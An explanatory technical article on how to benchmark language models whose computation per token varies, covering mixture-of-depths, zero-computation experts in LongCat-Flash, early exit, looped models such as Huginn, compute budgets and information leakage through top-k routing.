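# Evaluating language models that vary their own computation: mixture-of-depths, early exit and looped transformers

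## What is adaptive computation, and what do ordinary benchmark tests assume?

Adaptive computation is any neural network design in which the amount of computation differs between tokens, inputs or runs of the same model. Nearly all large language models use the standard transformer architecture, which puts every token through the same sequence of operations, whether the next word is obvious or hard to guess. Adaptive models can skip part of this sequence for some tokens, stop before its end, or run part of it several times. This can save computation or direct it to where it helps most, but it complicates testing, because a benchmark table gives one score per model and an adaptive model's score can change with the amount of computation it uses.

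### Layers, passes and FLOPs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each of these two parts adds its output to the vector that came in, an arrangement called a residual connection, so a token can skip a layer and still reach the next one in usable form. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

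A forward pass is one trip through the stack of layers. To generate text, a model runs a forward pass, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. At every layer, attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, from each earlier token. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. A token that skips a layer may therefore leave a gap in that layer's cache, which changes what later tokens can attend to. Servers also process many requests together in a batch, because handling one at a time leaves the hardware mostly idle.

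The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Each parameter (a learned number, or weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter per token, or 14 billion per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Attention needs additional FLOPs, especially in long texts. The online textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the ratio of attention FLOPs to all other FLOPs as T/(8D) for a model of typical proportions, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the length of the vectors. With vectors of about 8,000 numbers, attention takes as many FLOPs as everything else only when the text reaches around 64,000 tokens.

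The research group Epoch AI notes in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that the two-FLOP rule applies only when no parameters are shared between parts of the network. A model that runs the same layers four times uses those parameters four times per token, so its compute per token can't be calculated from its size alone.

### Two ways of testing a model

In likelihood scoring, the tester supplies a question together with each candidate answer, written out in full, and the model generates nothing. The score of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the answer's earlier tokens:

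log P(answer | question) = Σⱼ log P(tokenⱼ | question, token₁ … tokenⱼ₋₁)

In a multiple-choice test, each answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the model gets the item right if the correct answer scores highest. Every additional token lowers the sum, so testers often divide it by the answer's length. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and the tester compares it with a reference or, if it is code, runs it.

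Likelihood scoring takes much less computation than free generation. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count one forward pass per candidate answer for likelihood scoring and one per generated token for free generation. When they rewrote generation benchmarks for likelihood scoring, evaluation ran more than 35 times faster on average. Scores on the multiple-choice versions tracked scores on the originals well during training, but scoring the correct answer alone did not work as well. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, its average correlation with generated answers was −0.58. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while developers usually check generated answers once a model has learned to follow a question-and-answer format. *The CompMath-MCQ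 Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, uses likelihoods for models with public weights and generated text for closed models, because outsiders cannot obtain closed models' probabilities.

Scores depend on such choices even for ordinary transformers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups, which differed in how they posed the questions, normalised the likelihoods and averaged the results. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6. But these choices lie outside the model, so a tester can write them down and apply them to every model alike.

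### The assumption behind a benchmark table

An ordinary transformer gives a tester no comparable choice about what happens inside the network. As Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixture-of-Depths*, transformers use the same amount of compute on each token in a forward pass. (Strictly, attention takes more compute for tokens late in a long text, but the length of the text determines that amount and no setting changes it.) The weights therefore fix the computation per token, so two laboratories that download the same weights and use the same prompts and scoring rules will run the same operations, and it is reasonable to attribute the score to the weights.

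This assumption fails for Huginn, a looped model (a transformer that applies the same block of layers several times). Huginn's block has four layers, and the user chooses the loop count, the number of times the block runs. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports one Huginn checkpoint's scores on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The checkpoint gets 58.54% right with 8 loops, 64.67% with 16 and 65.21% with 32. The weights are the same in all three cases, but the repeated block accounts for 32, 64 and 128 layer applications per token.

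If an ordinary model scored 62% on the same test, it would beat Huginn at 8 loops and lose to it at 16. Because Huginn's score depends on its loop count as well as its weights, a table with one row for each model could show either as better without containing a wrong number. Speed also varies with the loop count. In a separate measurement, the same checkpoint produced 726 tokens a second at 8 loops, 380 at 16 and 201 at 32. A developer could report the accuracy at 32 loops beside the speed at 8, and both figures would be true of the same weights, though no single way of running the model achieves both.

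### The idea before 2024

In 2013, Yoshua Bengio proposed conditional computation for deep learning, in which a network activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each example. Deep networks at the time used every parameter on every example, as *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014) notes. In an example from *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015), if a picture seems to show a car, only the units that detect vehicles need to run.

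Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, varied how long a network runs rather than which of its parts run. He added a halting unit to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The unit gives a stopping probability after each round of computation, and the network moves to the next step once these probabilities add up to nearly one. The training objective penalises extra rounds, because otherwise the network tends to go on for as long as it can. In one test, the network had to decide whether a vector of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without the halting mechanism it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the mechanism and a low enough penalty, the average error fell below 5%. Graves also reported that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the size of the penalty, which he had to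 choose by hand.

Two years later, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, applied the halting rule to a transformer that repeats one layer, so that each position in the text could stop after a different number of steps. On questions about short stories, positions took an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. Step counts varied widely around these averages, and the halting rule made machine translation results slightly worse. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts that some later work kept the repeated layer but dropped the halting rule. A parallel line of work let networks stop at intermediate layers. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) traces it from image classifiers of 2016 to CALM, a 2022 method that lets a language model skip its remaining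 layers once its confidence in the next token is high enough.

### Four families of design

Mixture-of-depths, designed by Raposo and colleagues, lets tokens skip layers. A small learned router picks which tokens a layer processes, and the rest bypass it through the residual connection. A token that skips a middle layer can still go through later ones and draw on tokens that the skipped layer processed.

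Expert routing in its common form is not adaptive, because every token gets the same amount of expert computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's feed-forward network with many smaller or parallel ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. Different tokens use different parameters, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of expert FLOPs per token is constant. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two exceptions. Some implementations drop the surplus tokens when too many choose the same expert, and in a variant where experts choose tokens, one token may get several experts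 and another none.

LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters, is designed to vary the amount of computation it uses per token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes "zero-computation experts" that return their input unchanged. The router selects the same number of experts for every token, but some of them can be zero-computation experts. A token therefore activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, about 27 billion on average, and a controller adjusts the routing during training to keep that average steady.

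Early exit means producing a token from an intermediate layer without running the rest. In an ordinary stack of layers, the skipped layers then hold no keys and values for that token, so the software has to compute them later or approximate them (*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, 2026).

Looped models gain depth by running the same layers repeatedly. In the notation of *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), running a block of L layers U times gives the depth of an L × U layer model with the parameters of only L layers. Looping combines easily with early exit because the model can produce a prediction after any loop. Ouro, the looped model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), has a learned gate for early exit.

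| Family | Example | What differs between tokens or runs | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token routing around layers | Mixture-of-depths | Which layers process a token | Capacity: the largest number of tokens a layer may process in one pass |
| Expert routing with variable load | LongCat-Flash | How many working experts a token gets | The router's scores, held to an average during training |
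| Early exit | CALM | The layer at which a token leaves the stack | Exit threshold: the confidence above which computation stops |
| Looped layers | Huginn, Ouro | How often the repeated block runs | Loop count, chosen by the user or by an exit rule |

### Depth and visible reasoning

Many current models also vary their computation from case to case by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Each reasoning token requires another forward pass, so the total computation for an answer is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the computation per token. A model performs 12,800 layer applications whether it writes 400 tokens at 32 layers each or 800 tokens at 16 layers each, but there is no reason to expect the same score from both.

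Depth limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Written reasoning relaxes that limit, because the model can write an intermediate result into the text and attend to it in later passes. Depth can partly substitute for written reasoning. Le and colleagues describe a theoretical construction from 2025 in which a looped transformer reproduces the output of m written reasoning steps in m loops, but it also needs m extra token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads.

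A limit on reasoning tokens, the most familiar way of controlling effort, therefore still lets the computation per token vary, and answer length can vary even when the loop count is fixed. Likelihood scoring removes the variation in length because the model writes nothing, but it can also remove the adaptive computation being tested. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, November 2026), a layer-skipping method, runs the whole prompt at full depth and skips layers only while generating. For PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, the researchers therefore used a separately trained checkpoint that also skips layers while reading the prompt.

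### What a budget is set for

Papers on adaptive computation usually report scores at some budget, the amount of computation that a model is allowed or told to use. The word covers quite different arrangements. Zheng and colleagues sort nine methods for skipping layers, or parts of layers, by what the budget applies to:

| Method | Budget set for | What the budget controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-depths | Training run | How many tokens each routed layer may process |
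| D-LLM | Training run | A target depth, with a penalty for each token that departs from it |
| SkipGPT | Training run | The average share of attention and feed-forward parts that tokens execute |
| FlexiDepth | Training run | The strength of a penalty on executing layers |
| AdaSkip | Test run | A fixed selection of attention and feed-forward parts, the same for all tokens |
| GateSkip | Batch | Which of the batch's tokens execute each part, by their rank within the batch |
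| BUDDY | Request | The exact number of layers each token executes |
| L2A | Request | The combined cost of layers and attention heads, and when the model turns from reasoning to answering |
| AVERT | Request | The average share of layers executed over the tokens subject to routing |

A figure of 50% therefore means something different for each method. In a 32-layer model, BUDDY runs every token through 16 layers. AVERT can use 12 layers for one token and 20 for another, as long as the request averages 16 per token. GateSkip applies the figure to all the tokens in a batch, so a single request can end up above or below 50% depending on what else the server is processing.

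How to interpret scores at different budgets also depends on whether the budget is set for a training run, a test run or a single request. If it is set for a training run, the scores may come from different models. D-LLM needs a separate checkpoint for each target, and Zheng and colleagues had to train it 13 times to compare 13 budgets. A difference between two of its scores therefore combines the effect of computation with the effects of anything else that differed between the training runs. LongCat-Flash also belongs in this group, since its developers fixed the average load during training. If the budget is set for a request or a test run, the weights stay the same and only the computation changes. Huginn's loop count works this way, as does the model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which takes its loop count as an input.

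Some compute budgets don't specify an amount. FlexiDepth's penalty makes skipping more or less likely, much as Graves's time penalty did in 2016, but a user cannot set it to use 60% of the layers. Even when a user can set a target, the model may still miss it, so the target is distinct from realised compute, the amount the model actually uses on given inputs. AVERT comes close to its target, with an average error of at most 1.15 percentage points per request, but it was trained specifically to meet the budget.

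## How does mixture-of-depths decide which tokens a layer processes?

When a mixture-of-depths (MoD) model reads a complete text, each routed layer processes a set number of tokens and the router chooses only which ones, so the model always meets its compute target. Raposo and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose this design because processors run fastest on arrays of fixed size. Earlier methods, such as Graves's halting unit, made array sizes depend on the input.

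### From router weight to layer output

Suppose a sequence of 2,048 tokens reaches a routed layer with a capacity of 256. The router is a single vector of learned numbers, w, as long as each token's own vector xᵢ. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products gives each token one number, its router weight:

rᵢ = w · xᵢ

The layer processes the 256 tokens with the highest weights, an operation called top-k selection. Tokens compete only within their own sequence, and the cut-off is relative, so a weight that wins a place in one text may be too low in another. The output for each token has two cases:

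xᵢ → xᵢ + rᵢ · f(X̃)ᵢ  if rᵢ is among the C highest weights

xᵢ → xᵢ  otherwise

Here C is the capacity, X̃ is the set of selected tokens, and f is the layer's usual attention and feed-forward computation, which runs only on those tokens. The other 1,792 tokens pass through the residual connection unchanged.

Multiplying the layer's output by rᵢ makes the router trainable. Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the model's predictions, but selection alone provides no such direction for w, because a slight change to w usually leaves the same 256 tokens selected. With the multiplication, a slight change to w also changes the predictions. If a larger contribution from the layer would help, training raises that token's weight, which makes the token more likely to be selected. Raposo and colleagues also tried applying the weights to the tokens that bypass the layer, but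 found this unnecessary.

Raposo and colleagues considered choosing a path for each token separately, as many mixture-of-experts models do. This needs an extra training penalty to stop all the tokens from taking the same path. If too many are still assigned to the full layer, the software drops the surplus, often by position in the text. Top-k selection always drops the tokens with the lowest weights. But it ranks each token against later ones, which don't exist yet while a model is generating. Raposo and colleagues therefore also trained their models to predict the selection from each token alone.

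### A fixed total with a changing allocation

A 24-layer model might alternate full layers with routed layers that each process 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. Most of a layer's computation is proportional to the number of tokens it processes. By that measure, a routed layer uses an eighth as much compute as a full one, and the whole model uses as much as 12 + 12 × 0.125 = 13.5 full layers, or 56% of what 24 full layers would use.

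Attention also computes a score for each pair of tokens, and this computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. In a routed layer it falls to 1/64, so the model computes 12 + 12/64 ≈ 12.2 layers' worth of scores, or 51% of the ordinary amount. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, these scores make up only a ninth to a seventh of an ordinary model's computation at this text length, depending on the design of its feed-forward networks, so the overall figure stays close to 56%. Lowering the capacity would save little more, because the 12 full layers alone account for 50%.

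These totals are the same for every text of 2,048 tokens, but their allocation among tokens varies. The 12 routed layers have 12 × 256 = 3,072 places between them. If all 12 routers picked the same 256 tokens, those tokens would go through 24 layers and the rest through 12. If the routers spread the places as evenly as possible, half the tokens would go through 13 layers and half through 14. Both cases use the same number of FLOPs, so a tester who wants to know whether the difficult part of a question received more computation has to record the routing decisions.

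### What the 2024 experiments measured

Raposo and colleagues trained MoD models and ordinary transformers with equal training FLOPs and compared their loss, the average negative log-probability a model gives the actual next token. They first tuned the design at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, trying capacities from 12.5% to 95% of the sequence. Routing every second layer was crucial. Loss improved gradually as capacity fell to 12.5% and got worse below that. They then used the 12.5% setting in a larger comparison at 6 × 10¹⁸, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, with models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters.

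In a control experiment, random numbers replaced the learned weights, so each routed layer processed the same number of tokens, but selected at random. This model did much worse than both the ordinary transformer and the MoD model with a learned router. The benefit therefore depends on which tokens the layers process.

At equal training FLOPs, the best MoD models improved on the best ordinary ones by up to 1.5% in log-probability. They used as many FLOPs per forward pass as the ordinary models, because the compute saved by skipping went into extra parameters. The gains in speed came from smaller MoD models. One with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model, which was the same size, and completed each training step over 60% faster. Some variants combined a lower loss with faster steps, but the 1.5% and 60% figures come from different models. The faster model also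 trained on more text than the ordinary model, because each step used fewer FLOPs and it therefore took more steps to reach the same total.

The paper reports loss but no task benchmarks, so its results don't show how skipping layers affects particular abilities. Loss is averaged over all the tokens in a test text, and only a few of them may depend on recalling a number from much earlier or carrying a calculation through many steps. A model could get better or worse at either with hardly any change in its average loss. The training runs were also small by current standards. LongCat-Flash took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, assuming roughly six FLOPs per active parameter per training token, which is about 30,000 times as many as the paper's largest run.

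### Skipped tokens and later attention

A routed layer computes no key or value for a token it skips, so later tokens cannot attend to that token there. In the example above, a selected token can attend to at most 255 earlier tokens, compared with up to 2,047 in a full layer. Suppose a medical record gives a dose near the beginning and is followed by a question about that dose. If a routed layer skips the dose, the question's tokens cannot retrieve it at that layer, however much computation they receive.

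The dose becomes visible again at the next full layer. This may help explain why alternating the layers mattered so much. Raposo and colleagues concluded that the network tolerates low capacities as long as it has frequent opportunities for full attention and feed-forward computation.

A single router weight therefore has to reflect both how much the layer would improve a token's own prediction and how useful the token will be to later ones. These can conflict, since the word after a token may be easy to predict even when later predictions depend on that token. Raposo and colleagues suggested routing a token's query (the vector it uses to look up earlier tokens) separately from its key and value, so that a token could attend to earlier tokens at some layer without later tokens being able to attend to it there, or the reverse.

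Raposo and colleagues also found that the routers sent some tokens through every routed layer and sent others around those layers whenever possible. In a preliminary analysis, the heavily processed tokens tended to be those where the model's prediction had higher entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. This does not establish that the model spends more computation on harder tokens, because they gave no figure for the strength of the correlation and entropy is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For example, the word after "My name is" is highly uncertain however much computation the model uses.

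### Routing by attention

Later work changed both how models choose tokens and what the tokens skip. Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, dispensed with the learned router. Their method, A-MoD, scores each token by the average attention it received in the previous layer:

rᵢ = (1 / HN) · Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ,ⱼᵢ

N is the number of tokens, H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer), and aₕ,ⱼᵢ is the attention that token j pays to token i in head h. The method adds no parameters and doesn't multiply the layer's output by the score, so it changes an existing model less when developers convert it to MoD.

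A-MoD was tested on image classifiers, whose tokens are patches of a picture. In the smallest model, at 50% capacity, accuracy on the ImageNet test was 71.8% with A-MoD and 69.8% with the original MoD's learned router. An ordinary model with layers removed to bring it to a similar number of FLOPs scored 71.1%, so the learned router did worse than simply making the network shallower. In the largest model, A-MoD scored 82.8% and the learned router 82.0%, both above the shortened model's 80.3%. A-MoD would need changes for text generation, because the average it computes for each token includes attention from later tokens.

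### Mixture-of-Recursions

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim et al., 2025) applies top-k selection to a looped model. Every token goes through the repeated block once, and a router then selects the tokens that go through it again. In a model with up to three loops, the block processes all the tokens, then two-thirds of them, then one-third, for an average of two loops per token. Unlike in MoD, a token that drops out of the loop cannot return to it. The model's first and last layers have their own weights and process every token.

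Unlike the 2024 MoD experiments, these included task benchmarks. The table shows results at 16.5 × 10¹⁸ training FLOPs, with accuracy averaged over six tests. Parameter counts exclude embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Looped, 2 loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6% |
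| Looped, 3 loops for every token | 118 million | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5% |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to 2 loops | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to 3 loops | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6% |

The best routed model has about half the parameters of the ordinary one and scores higher, but by only 0.8 points. Looping every token twice without routing gives 0.3 of those points. The routed model's gain comes mostly from two tests, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the models score 28.1% and 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The routed model also trained on 7 billion more tokens, because it used fewer FLOPs per token and could process more text within the same budget. When Bae and colleagues trained both models on 20 billion tokens, the routed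 model still scored 42.9%, with 25% fewer training FLOPs.

In the table, the routed model with up to three loops has slightly higher loss than the ordinary transformer but also slightly higher accuracy. Differences this small may be noise, but they are of the same order as the improvements Raposo and colleagues found with MoD, so a 1.5% gain in log-probability doesn't guarantee a better benchmark score.

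The details of routing affect accuracy. In one variant, the model assigned each token its number of loops at the start instead of selecting tokens again before each loop, and accuracy fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. In another, all loops reused the keys and values from the first loop, so tokens that had dropped out stayed visible to later tokens, and accuracy was 41.9%. Restoring visibility did not help here, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of hiding tokens because the remaining tokens also lost their updated keys and values.

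The performance of Mixture-of-Recursions also depended on model size. In a wider comparison with up to three loops, it had a higher loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but matched and often beat it at sizes from 360 million to 1.7 billion, particularly with smaller training budgets.

Bae and colleagues interpret the routing as giving more loops to more important words. In their example, content-rich words such as "Drugs" went through three loops. But "and" and a line break went through two, while moderately important words usually went through one, which fits their interpretation poorly.

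### Experts that do nothing

Raposo and colleagues also combined MoD with mixture-of-experts by adding "no-op" experts, which perform no computation, to a layer's ordinary experts. This worked distinctly better than reducing the ordinary experts' capacity and dropping the surplus tokens. They thought this was because the model learned to route some tokens to the no-op experts, whereas with reduced capacity, tokens were dropped when the expert they were routed to was full.

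LongCat-Flash applies the same idea in a much larger model. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, each layer has 512 working experts and 256 zero-computation experts, and the router selects 12 of the 768 for every token. On average, about eight of the 12 are working experts. Without correction, the model tends to use the zero-computation experts too little, so the developers add a bias to each working expert's routing score. After each training step, the bias rises if the expert received less than its target share of tokens and falls if it received more. The bias affects which experts the router selects but does not directly change the weight given to their outputs.

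After about 20 billion training tokens, the average number of working experts per token settled within 1% of its target, but individual tokens still varied widely, with a standard deviation of about three experts. The published range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters seems to describe the design's limits rather than measured usage. If the lower end assumes no working experts at any layer and the upper end assumes 12 at every layer, each additional expert per layer adds about 1.06 billion parameters. Eight per layer would then bring the total to about 27 billion, which matches the published average.

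To test the mechanism, the developers compared two smaller models with equal average computation. The first used eight working experts for every token, or 6 billion active parameters. The second selected 12 experts per token, but some were zero-computation experts, so its active parameters ranged from 4.2 to 7.0 billion. The second model had a consistently lower loss.

LongCat-Flash differs from MoD in two ways that affect testing. Its tokens skip only expert computation and still take part in attention, so later tokens can attend to a lightly processed token at every layer. Its controller also adjusts the average computation per token over large training batches, whereas MoD fixes the total computation for each sequence. A particular benchmark can therefore use more or less computation per token than the published average.

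*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some idea of which texts would use less computation. The method adds zero-computation experts to already trained models. When applied to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it produced a model that used more computation on tokens where it was uncertain, and notably less on code and mathematical expressions than on natural text. The allocation followed the properties of individual tokens within an answer, not the overall difficulty of the task, so a hard coding test could use less computation per token than an easy test in prose.

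At least one widely used model of 2026 routes tokens in this way. The Chinese company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on June 30. The model uses zero-computation experts and activates 33 to 56 billion parameters per token, about 48 billion on average, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a report on the news site DoNews. A preview version had by then reached the top three by number of calls on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

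The published tables show little of this variation. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives a single figure of about 48 billion active parameters and one score per benchmark, without mentioning zero-computation experts. 每日经济新闻's *美团技术团队发布LongCat-2.5* (2026) also gives a single figure of about 48 billion for the successor, which Meituan released on November 2. Such figures may not be measurements. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), whose large experimental models build on the LongCat-Flash design, calculates active parameters from the developers' target for the average number of working experts.

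## Can other text change how much computation a token receives?

Under top-k selection, whether a layer processes a token depends on the token's competitors as well as on its own router weight. The competitors make up the routing pool, the set of tokens that compete for places in a layer or expert. Suppose that a layer has three places and that a sixth token, "daily", joins a pool of five:

| Token | Router weight | Processed in a pool of five? | Processed in a pool of six? |
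|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | No | No |
| dose | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| is | 0.3 | No | No |
| five | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| milligrams | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| daily | 0.7 | – | Yes |

The router weight of "milligrams" stays at 0.6, but the layer now skips that token because "daily" has a higher weight. If "daily" is the next word of the same text, a later token has changed how the layer processes an earlier one. This cannot happen in an ordinary language model, where tokens cannot attend to later ones. If "daily" comes from another user's prompt in the same batch, one user's text has changed how much computation another's receives.

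If the amount of computation a token receives depends on later tokens, likelihood scores can be distorted, and the model can't use plain top-k selection during generation. If it depends on other prompts, a score can change even though the model and the question stay the same.

### Later tokens in the same text

Likelihood scoring requires each token's probability to depend only on the text before it, and top-k selection violates this requirement. The model predicts each token from the position just before it, but whether a layer processes that position depends partly on later tokens, including the one being predicted. Researchers call such a calculation non-causal. It still runs normally because the software has the complete text and can rank all its tokens.

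The resulting score is valid only for tasks in which the model may look ahead, such as classifying a complete document. It has two faults as a measure of prediction. First, the probabilities of all possible answers need not add up to one, because each answer helps determine its own probability. Second, in a multiple-choice test, the question's tokens compete for processing with different answer tokens each time. A layer might process the word "not" in the question when answer A follows but skip it when answer B follows, so the two scores would be based on different processing of the same question.

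During generation, the model can't rank the newest token against later ones because they don't exist yet. If it ranked that token alone, the token would always be in the top k, and the model would process every token in full. Raposo and colleagues tested two substitutes that decide from each token's own vector. One adds a term to the training objective that pushes the router's output, converted to a number between 0 and 1, above 0.5 for tokens in the top k and below 0.5 for the rest. During generation, the layer processes every token whose output is above 0.5. This term affected the main training objective by about 0.2 to 0.3%. The other substitute is a small separate network that learns to predict whether a token will be in the top k. Its errors don't feed back into the rest of the model, so it leaves the main objective unchanged.

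Predictions of this kind matched top-k selection 97 to 99% of the time, but at a capacity of 12.5%, a predictor that always chose "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time. In a layer with 256 places for 2,048 tokens, an error rate of 3% means about 61 wrong decisions, and 1% means about 20. Errors also accumulate over layers. If they were independent, a token in a model with 12 routed layers would have a 69% chance of following its top-k route through all of them at 97% accuracy, and an 89% chance at 99%.

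These errors seem to do little harm to prediction. Raposo and colleagues tested their models with predicted routing on 256,000 held-out sequences, about 500 million tokens, and saw little degradation compared with top-k selection. Some MoD models still outperformed the best ordinary transformer. But the test measured average loss on existing text, which doesn't capture the effects of a badly chosen token in free generation, where that token becomes part of the text the model continues.

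Replacing top-k selection with a cut-off also makes the computation budget an expected amount instead of a fixed one, because a layer processes every token that scores above the cut-off, however many there are. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 12.5% of tokens were processed in the model that Raposo and colleagues analysed, as intended, but the share could differ on a mathematics test or in a language that was rare in training. If 20% of a test's tokens exceeded the cut-off, the 24-layer model described earlier would use as much computation as 12 + 12 × 0.2 = 14.4 full layers instead of 13.5, or about 7% more. A tester would have to count the processed tokens to know the actual share.

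### How much information can leak

A model trained with top-k selection might learn to exploit it. If a token's routing contains information about what comes next, the training loss can fall without any real improvement in prediction.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, studied this risk in expert-choice routing, where each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. They counted the possible assignments of tokens to experts. If a token uses K of N experts on average, and R = K/N, the assignments in one layer can carry more than this many bits per token:

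K · log₂((1 − R) / R)

With an average of two out of 16 experts, this is 2 × log₂ 7 ≈ 5.6 bits per layer, or over 50 bits in a model with nine such layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. But the calculation gives how much information routing could carry in principle, not how much a trained model passes on.

To test whether leakage occurs in practice, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters and varied the size of the routing pool. With pools of 512 tokens, a quarter of a training sequence, the loss was abnormally low, about 10% below its level with pools of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the batch's tokens before forming the pools, so that a token no longer competed mainly with its own continuation. They concluded that leakage prevents reliable evaluation of a model's performance.

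Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, argue that much less information can leak in practice. Top-k selection compares each token's score with a cut-off, the k-th highest score. Each decision depends only on the token's own score and the cut-off, so information about later tokens can enter only through the cut-off. A cut-off stored in b bits carries at most b bits of information. This limit applies to the whole pool of tokens, so leakage per token shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

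Sun and colleagues also prove that the larger limit would be attainable if numbers were infinitely precise. Suppose the cut-off lies between 0 and 1 and the first token scores 0.5. Whether the expert selects that token shows which half of the range contains the cut-off. If the next token's score is in the middle of that half, the next decision halves the range again. Each decision made this way reveals one more binary digit of the cut-off, so a cut-off with enough digits could encode the decisions for the entire pool.

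The finite limit is consistent with the leakage Wang and colleagues observed. In their example of nine layers with 16 experts each, 16-bit cut-offs could carry 9 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 bits per pool. That is up to 4.5 bits per token in a pool of 512 tokens, easily enough for a 10% fall in loss. The limit falls to 1.1 bits per token in a pool of 2,048 tokens and to less than 0.005 in a pool of 512,000.

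An MoD layer has only one cut-off. With 12 routed layers and pools of 2,048 tokens, 16-bit cut-offs could leak at most 12 × 16 / 2,048 ≈ 0.09 bits per token. The reported benefit of MoD is also small. For a model with a loss of 2.8, or about 4 bits per token, a 1.5% improvement is 0.06 bits. The limit therefore doesn't rule out leakage as the source of the gain. The test with predicted routing is better evidence against that explanation, because some MoD models still beat the best ordinary transformer when they had no access to later tokens.

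### Learning the cut-off in advance

Expert Threshold routing, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, avoids looking ahead in training as well as in testing. Each expert has a cut-off and processes every token that scores above it. At each training step, the software moves the cut-off slightly towards the k-th highest score in the current batch:

new cut-off = 0.999 × old cut-off + 0.001 × k-th highest score

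The cut-off therefore averages over roughly 1,000 batches, or 500 million tokens, so no single token noticeably affects it. Training starts with 4,000 steps of top-k selection because the early estimates are unreliable. As with MoD's substitutes, an expert's load matches its target only on average.

Sun and colleagues also trained models with top-k selection over pools of various sizes. These models had 575 million parameters, of which an average of 195 million were active per token. In testing, they all used learned cut-offs, so later tokens could not affect the selection. CORE is a collection of language tasks on which guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 100.

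| Pool size in training (tokens) | Training loss | Test loss | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 | 17.91 |
| 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 | 18.83 |
| 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 | 18.75 |
| 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 | 19.94 |

Expert Threshold routing reached a test loss of 2.844 and a CORE score of 19.88, close to the results with the largest pool.

The model with the smallest pools did worst. Its loss was 0.036 higher in testing than in training, while the gap for the others was at most 0.005. Sun and colleagues attribute the large gap to noise. The k-th highest score among 2,000 tokens varies considerably from pool to pool, so this model trained with cut-offs that often differed from those used in testing. Losing access to later tokens would also raise the test loss, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Either way, a tester who kept top-k selection for likelihood scoring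 could overrate this model.

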